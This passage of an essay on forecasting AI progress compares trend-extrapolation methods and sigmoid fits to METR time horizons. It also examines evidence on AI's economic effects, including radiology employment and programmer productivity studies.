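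Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. All the formulas made fairly large errors even at short range, and the errors grew slowly over longer horizons. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is typical of overfitting, because a curve with more adjustable constants can fit the noise in the data as well as the trend.

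Moore's and Wright's laws predicted costs about equally well because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two formulas give the same curve when it does. The data therefore can't show whether costs would have kept falling if production had stopped growing. AI forecasters have the same problem because computation and performance have grown exponentially together. A line that relates performance to release dates doesn't show what would happen if companies stopped increasing the computation.

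Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts should be expected to be. They described the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Every year y changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so the best forecast starts from the latest value and not from the trend line. If costs are unusually low this year, a forecaster should not expect them to return to the old line. Apart from a constant factor, the expected squared error of a forecast is

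τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster. With m = 5, the terms are 5 and 5 for a forecast five years ahead, but 20 and 80 for a forecast twenty years ahead. Someone who extends a seven-year record of AI progress by another seven years should expect about half the squared error to come from having the slope wrong.

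Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were about double the prediction until Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

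Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Using 33 years of past changes, the method forecasts a price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. So even with a long and fairly regular trend, the price 17 years later is uncertain by a factor of about eight in either direction. The method gives about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

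These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They judged this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster halfway through would not have had. The test therefore shows that established improvement tends to continue, but not that every promising early trend becomes established. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have more erratic costs. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, halved in cost about every ten months, while METR's original time horizon doubled every seven. If the same relation holds for AI, its trend lines need wider error bands than those of almost any technology in these data.

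Most technology forecasts are about events, such as the first driverless truck, rather than the value of a cost series. In 2012 Carie Mullins of The Tauri Group, a consultancy, examined forecasts of this kind for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing, and forecasts from numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

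*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the project's journal article, tested nine attributes of a forecast. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. That fits the use of trend lines to predict when AI will reach a level of computation or a test score, but it gives less support for using them to judge what an AI at that level could do. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found something similar in a famous 1967 list of a hundred innovations. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and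 communication had come true on time, compared with fewer than half of the whole list.

These percentages deserve limited weight. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that such retrospectives, including the one by Fye and colleagues, share serious weaknesses. Long-range forecasts are often too vague to check and rarely come with a confidence level, so a high score may partly reflect easy predictions.

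The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided those problems by writing the questions himself. Between 1984 and 2003, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past beat the experts, and formal statistical models beat them by far more (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). One reason, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, is that people gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo.

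Both sides of the AI dispute can claim this result. On most of Tetlock's questions, continuing the trend and expecting little change give the same prediction. With AI they give opposite predictions, because continued growth at the same rate would change the world. Someone who expects ordinary life to go on and someone who expects time horizons to keep doubling both predict that the status quo will continue, but they hold different quantities constant.

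### Misses in both directions

Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be wrong in individual cases. Scott Alexander collects some of these exceptions in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay criticizes the habit of answering any forecast with the remark that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander accepts that this is true, but thinks people keep declaring too soon that a trend is bending. The table adds world population, a trend that did bend.

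| Quantity | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | On a simple extrapolation, planes keep getting faster | The record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h |
| World population | On a simple extrapolation, growth continues at its mid-century pace | The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since |
| Solar power | Official projections show installation levelling off | Installation kept growing |
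| Birth rates in countries where they are falling | UN projections show the decline slowing down | The decline continued at much the same pace |

The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, with jets replacing propellers as propellers approached their limit, until it stopped rising in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane, the X-15, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. Alexander attributes the end of the trend to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. Few people needed to fly faster, and each further gain cost more.

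The solar projections come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Alexander says that in each edition the agency projected that the latest year's surge would level off, and each time it did not. The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on assumptions about policy, so they are less clearly failed forecasts than Alexander suggests. But planners who used them as forecasts would have underestimated solar growth year after year. Alexander acknowledges that birth rates may finally have levelled off in South Korea, while they continue to fall in Colombia and Chile.

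He chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often official bodies predict a bend too early. Someone else could compile a similar list of exponentials that failed. The cases do suggest that asking what keeps a curve going is more useful than asking whether it must bend. Solar panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, and the lower prices attracted more buyers, so growth helped pay for further growth. Each gain in airspeed, by contrast, made the next one harder to justify.

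### A sigmoid through METR's data

Alexander gives first place in his collection to a forecast about AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid to them:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two constants set the steepness and the timing. In the best fit, the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. On this curve, the slowdown had already begun when Ge and colleagues published in February 2026. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

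To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the curve and the measured horizons. It was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The size of this gap depends mostly on how one measures error.

In an invented example, an early model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a recent one has 160. A curve that puts the early model at 8 minutes is off by a factor of two, which adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. If it puts the recent model at 176 minutes, it is off by only 10%, but that adds 256. Squared error on the raw horizons therefore favors whichever curve passes closest to the last few models. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the twofold error would count about 50 times as much as the 10% error. Ge and colleagues don't state the unit for their scores, but if it is minutes, missing one model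 by 71 minutes would account for the exponential's entire score, even if the other 14 were exactly right.

Another of their results shows that these scores are weak evidence about the shape of progress. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model that includes METR's curve as a special case, so it could not have scored worse than METR's curve if they had chosen its constants to minimize the same error. It did score worse, at 2,875, because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead.

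Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the comparison "is not fair", since each method optimizes something different, and that they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. A sigmoid has three constants and an exponential has two, which gives the sigmoid an advantage when curves are scored this way. The formula that Nagy and colleagues rejected had the same advantage in their comparison. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

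The data could not rule out a plateau. A sigmoid at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below its initial exponential, and at a quarter of the ceiling it is 25% below. Ordinary scatter between models hides differences of that size, so by the time a ceiling shows clearly in the data, growth is already close to the inflection point. For the same reason, small shifts in the last few points can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

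#### When one sigmoid follows another

Ge and colleagues prefer a model with two sigmoids. One describes the base model, which improves with size and data, and the other describes the reasoning ability that developers have added since 2024. They multiply the two because reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much more capable. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning.

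They support this with a theorem about k innovations that arrive at regular intervals. Capability is the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time and α, which must be at least 2, is the spacing between inflection points. Well before its inflection point each sigmoid grows like e^x, and well after it the sigmoid is almost flat. At the start all k are growing, so the product grows like e^(kx). After the first innovation levels off, the growth rate falls towards k − 1, then k − 2, and so on, until the last one is exhausted and capability stops rising. A forecaster who looks at a short stretch of this curve could easily take it for an exponential.

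With a fixed stock of innovations, though, the growth rate falls at every step. The curve stays exponential only if new innovations keep replacing the spent ones. METR's trend became steeper after 2024, which this version of the theorem does not produce, although a large new innovation such as reasoning could. As Ge and colleagues say, only knowledge of the field, not the theorem, can show whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

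#### What later models did

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the fitted inflection date, had a horizon of nearly two hours, so the simple sigmoid can't rise much above four hours. That same February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, later corrected down somewhat. The next comparison is for September 2026.

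| | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid of Ge and colleagues | about 4 hours |
| METR's original trend, extended from o3 | about 10 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, as measured | about 40 hours |

METR has revised its set of tasks since the original fit, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the revision can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap. The two-part model does better for a while because it stays close to METR's original line until July 2026 and then flattens. But METR's line was also far too low by September.

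The sigmoid forecast clearly failed, and Alexander presents the episode as a victory for the exponential. But the exponential with a seven-month doubling time also missed, because progress was faster than it predicted, a possibility neither side had been arguing about. Each forecast has been checked against only a few new models, which share many methods, so the results are closer to a single test than to a series of tests.

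### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. People understand AI less well. They can estimate the cost of a data centre, but they don't know why scaling laws work, or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data when old ones run short.

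For the part that nobody understands, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose that it will last T years in total and that we come across it at a random moment, after t years. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend survives another s years if T is greater than t + s, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + s). So

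chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so t is seven years. The chance that the era lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it lasts another seven is 50%. Seven years is therefore the median remaining life, though he calls it the average. The mean is infinite because the distribution leaves a small chance of enormously long survival.

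The formula is sound if its assumptions hold, but none of them clearly does. For example, it requires a starting date, and people can reasonably choose different ones.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 13% |
| 1965, Moore's law for transistors | 61 years | 3% |

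The answer also depends on what counts as an ending. Alexander says the rule predicts when a trend "changes shape". METR's line arguably changed shape in 2024, when it became steeper. If that was a real change, the current trend's age should be counted from 2024, and the rule gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so this is no reason to expect a plateau.

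People also don't look at trends at random moments. They start arguing about a curve once its results are impressive, and a sigmoid adds the most per year around its inflection point. If attention peaks there, Lindy's law overestimates how much growth remains. In 1976, after 73 years of powered flight, the law would have given the rise in the airspeed record about a 3% chance of ending within two years, but the rise ended that year. One such failure doesn't refute a rule that gives probabilities, but nobody has tested this one on a large, unbiased set of trends, as Farmer and Lafond tested theirs.

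The most serious objection is that the rule measures a trend only in years, while exponential growth multiplies the resources required each year. If training computation keeps growing at least fourfold a year, then in seven years it will be more than 16,000 times today's level. Seven years of past growth is no evidence that anyone can supply that much. Someone who knows only a trend's age may have to rely on it, but AI forecasters also know a good deal about chips and budgets, so they don't have to rely on age alone.

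Alexander's argument still works against sceptics who are certain that AI will level off before some alarming point. They need to explain what will stop it, since ignorance alone doesn't justify their certainty. But ignorance doesn't justify enthusiasts' confidence that the trend will continue either. The rule gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years, which is too high to ignore, and only even odds for a forecast that needs it to hold until 2033.

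### What could bend the AI curves

Money is the easiest input to reason about. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, its computation grows fourfold a year, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed. The cost of the largest run then triples every year and exceeds $250 billion after five years. That is close to 1% of US GDP, the ceiling on spending in Cotra's model. After that, computation could grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy expands. It would take at least two years to double, instead of six months.

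How much AI progress would slow as a result depends on how strongly it responds to computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer from two assumptions. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need computation. Combining these with the observation that horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they get

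growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research computation

where c is a constant. If the growth of computation halves, so does the growth of the horizon. In the example above, computation starts to double four to five times more slowly, and a horizon that had doubled every four months would take about a year and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues looked for evidence in two families of published models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods. As their theory requires, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and the slope was similar in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for how far each model's balance of size and training data was from the most efficient one. However, the line bent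 slightly downwards at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. They also estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending up to 2030, under which computation would grow at its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, at 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them would happen after the slowdown starts.

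Progress since they wrote has made part of this forecast less relevant. A working month of 167 hours is only about two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI will get there in the spring of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Joel Becker, one of the three, now writes on joelbkr that remarkable milestones will probably arrive before a shortage of computation has time to matter. The slowdown is more likely to delay the 80% milestone. Claude Opus 4.6 managed only about an hour at that level in February 2026, and 167 hours is more than seven doublings from there. Even at four months each, those doublings would take until the second half of 2028.

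The model's main weakness is that it gives researchers no independent role. Neither human nor AI researchers can speed up algorithmic progress, so the model rules out by assumption the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and Becker later called the assumption perhaps "overly aggressive". The model also has the same problem that Nagy and colleagues found with Moore's and Wright's laws. When two quantities grow steadily together, a constant ratio between them fits the past whether or not one causes the other.

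*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a weaker link between computation and progress. In its model, the pace of progress depends on the amount of research computation, not its growth rate, and quadrupling the amount only doubles the pace. If computation stopped growing, progress would continue in this model, but in the model of Whitfill and colleagues the growth rate of the horizon would fall towards zero. Both relations are assumptions, and the difference between them matters more than any detail of the spending forecasts. In a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers judged that progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen only half as much. But they gave considerable weight to every input, and so many answered "no effect" or "all progress lost" that some had probably misunderstood the question.

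Physical shortages could slow the growth of computation before the money runs out. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed limited data, difficulties in producing chips, high costs and a lack of local electricity as potential bottlenecks. A company can build data centers where power is available and replace scarce text with model-generated data. A chip shortage is harder to get around, because every developer needs chips for both training and experiments. People who list obstacles tend to see them more clearly than the ways around them, which is one reason naive extrapolation has often been more accurate than better-informed pessimism. But workarounds take time to develop, and the next one may not be ready when the last is exhausted.

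The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario in which progress stalls by 2030 because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, computation or other inputs run short, investment drops, or no major new algorithms appear. In this scenario, AI in 2030 can quickly do various tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of human help. AI has already passed that level on METR's 50% horizon, so a stall that began now would leave more capable systems than the scenario describes. On the 80% horizon, the description still fits current AI fairly well.

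Running finished models also uses chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* divides computation among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. If customer demand cut the share for capability research from a half to a quarter, progress in the paper's model would slow by 29%. But customers also pay for the next generation of chips, so demand for AI can slow research this year and speed it up later. The later speedup depends on people continuing to find more capable models worth their price. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a week's work needs about two attempts on average, plus someone to recognize which attempt succeeded, and the buyer pays for all of it.

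## From capability curves to effects in the economy

Capability curves leave out the work of adopting an AI system. Besides checking the system's output, a firm has to connect it to company data, decide who answers for its mistakes and change the jobs around it. People who forecast rapid change assume that firms will do this in months or a few years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the economy would change slowly even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

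### Why a capable system can take decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes. Researchers invent methods, such as language models; companies turn them into products; people and firms adopt the products; and adoption then spreads through society, which often requires new laws, habits and ways of organizing a firm. Each process has its own speed limit, so a jump in capability doesn't produce an equal jump in the economy.

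Reliability is the main obstacle to turning a method into a useful product. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving, which supplies more data. But this has taken more than two decades, since developers could expand the driving only as fast as safety allowed. Reliability also makes a large difference to METR's time horizons, which are many times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

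Test scores can hide such problems. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembered knowledge, while preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that treatment had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple, decades-old techniques, largely because institutions can understand how those fail.

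Their main historical case is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The gains came after they redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training, which took experiments in one industry after another.

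User counts can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, a larger share than had used personal computers three years after the first mass-market PC. But most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because AI might help to redesign the workplace that adopts it, as a dynamo could not. A capable enough AI might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or learn the firm's routines by watching. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate the objection, arguing that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and that privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how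 much a system used in one firm can learn from another firm's experience.

So the disagreement depends partly on where AI can learn a job. The blog Second Thoughts compares the essay with *AI 2027* in *Lab vs. Life*, subtitled "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If developers can train a general worker in the laboratory, every firm can hire it at once and much of the delay disappears. If the system has to learn each occupation through real and sometimes expensive mistakes, the delay applies to developers too, and a curve of laboratory test scores won't show that delay.

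### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on productivity directly, using a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the gain in an economy's productivity equals the share of output that comes from the affected tasks multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil gives rounded numbers for this calculation.

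1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth its cost in 23% of those. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
3. On the tasks that firms do automate, they save about 30% of labour costs. Labour is about half the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

The affected share is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy, and a 15% cost saving on that share comes to 0.7%. Acemoglu's 2024 draft gave an upper estimate of 0.71% over ten years, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Erdil gets 0.8% because he counts a 15% fall in cost as 17.6% more output for the same money. Either way, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

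Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for what he calls "LLMs, but better". He objects that it assumes AI can do only a fixed set of tasks, although in ten years AI will probably do many that it could not do at all when Acemoglu wrote. The next table replaces the three inputs, one after another, with invented and much more generous values.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
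| Acemoglu's, as rounded by Erdil | 0.7% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 3% |
| They do so, and half of all tasks are exposed | 7.5% |
| They do so, half of all tasks are exposed, and costs fall by 50% | 25% |

The last row is 36 times the first, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI's abilities stay roughly where they were. But 25% over ten years is only about 2.3% a year, which would roughly double the growth rate of a rich country and fall far short of explosive growth. The theorem is also accurate only for small changes, so the lower rows are rough.

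AI could cause explosive growth only through something the multiplication leaves out, such as faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly criticizes Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while setting aside the most important ways AI could affect it.

Acemoglu thinks even his small figure could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. He and Erdil agree that the tasks AI handled in 2023 are a poor sample of what it will attempt by 2034, but Erdil expects estimates based on them to be too low. Progress in programming has so far supported Erdil. Acemoglu's caution looks more justified for tasks that call for judgement, where models were still weak in METR's November tests.

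### The radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the best-known forecast that AI would eliminate a profession. He told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Inside Story quotes him comparing a radiologist to a cartoon coyote who is already over the edge of the cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

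The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed. The argument was persuasive at the time because deep learning had just become very good at classifying images, and radiologists classify images for a living.

Ten years later, AI does part of a radiologist's work well. *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image. But Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Smithsonian Magazine that even a system that is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist makes some mistakes that no person would make. Somebody then has to check many correct answers to find the rare wrong one, which reduces the time saved.

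Employment of radiologists went up. The Mayo Clinic now has 55% more radiology staff than a decade ago, and the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists told CNN that doctors order more scans than they used to and that the population is ageing.

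Growing demand can outweigh a gain in efficiency. In an invented example, AI cuts the time a radiologist needs for each scan by 20%, while the number of scans rises by 40%. The total work is then 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 times what it was, so hospitals need 12% more radiologists. If the number of scans had stayed the same, they would have needed 20% fewer.

Something closer to Hinton's forecast did happen at iKang Healthcare, a Chinese company that has more than 150 branches for preventive check-ups and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that iKang now has AI read its images first and employs fewer radiologists. Preventive screening probably suits automation better than hospital work because it produces many similar images, most of them from healthy people. The company also reorganized its work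 around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but this did not take decades.

Hinton has since said that he was too quick and looked too narrowly at image analysis, but had the direction right (interview summarized in The Decoder). That is a fair account of his prediction. His advice was worse, because it could do harm even if the prediction was only a decade early. A physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such forecasts, and the field they avoided turned out to need more doctors.

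Radiology, which sceptics often cite as proof that adoption is slow, supports their case less directly than it seems to. Much of Hinton's mistake was about capability, because he treated one task as the whole job. Nobody has built a system that can do everything a radiologist does, so the case doesn't show how long hospitals would take to adopt one.

### Programmers, who should be quickest

Adoption should be quickest in software. No regulator has to approve a coding assistant, the tools are easy to install, and the users know how computers work. Researchers have measured the tools' effect on work more carefully there than in most occupations.

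*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

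The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. It also tested AI on code that the participants knew intimately, where unaided people perform best. It is still the best evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, which is a reason to distrust the self-reports that companies use to measure how much AI speeds up research.

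METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers.

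The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to run such a trial, because the people who benefit most refuse to be in the group without it. So METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about both speed and value. METR (2026) reports that respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, while their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. This difference could arise if people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as making an elaborate chart that would have taken hours by hand but matters little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

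#### A company that set out to double its output

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review before they are added to the product.

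The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

How much of this was due to AI is less certain. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods attribute too much to a general upward trend that AI was itself causing, which is plausible but hard to prove without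 random assignment.

The gains also varied with the age of the code. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more in projects started since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the first METR trial, which also used old, complicated code. Most established companies have a lot of such code. He and colleagues also think the gains at their company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, are closer to the upper end of what to expect than to the average.

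#### From code to products

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched AI users to similar programmers and compared their output after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

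They attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. To measure how well AI can stand in for those steps, they estimated an elasticity of substitution, which would be zero if AI and human effort were useful only in fixed proportions. Their estimate was 0.25. A standard formula with this elasticity and, as an invented simplification, equal weights on the two inputs is

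output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is work done with AI and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. On these assumptions, programmers have already collected nearly all the benefit they can get from faster coding alone.

The formula holds H fixed, but the company that He and colleagues studied shows how H can change. Pull requests tripled there while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company let AI do more of the reviewing, so the share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved code without comment more often. The share of changes that programmers had to undo did not rise, but this coarse measure could miss defects that take longer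 to appear.

Demirer and colleagues found the bottleneck the slow-diffusion view predicts, in an industry where adoption should be easy. He and colleagues found that one company removed part of a similar bottleneck within a year by giving the work to AI. If the quality of that company's code holds up, other companies will probably do the same, and the figure for releases will start to catch up with the figure for commits. If hidden defects accumulate, companies that gave the work to AI will have to bring human reviewers back.

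### Firms, young workers and revenue

Outside software, the evidence is broader but less precise. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by half a point a month, most American firms will use AI in a little under five years. That would be fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but slow compared with the growth of AI time horizons, which double every few months. The survey also has a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor found in earlier ones, because it counts a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganized around it.

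Effects on employment should appear first among beginners, whose tasks are often the easiest to hand over to AI. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have used payroll records to compare age groups in occupations where AI can do more or less of the work. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

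Critics point out that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so young programmers would have fared worse even without AI. The economists try to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. This removes shocks that affect everyone there equally, but not shocks that affect junior programmers more. The result is consistent with both sides of the larger argument, because rapid automation would begin with job losses in one age group and a few occupations, and an ordinary technology also causes such losses among the workers it competes with most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs.

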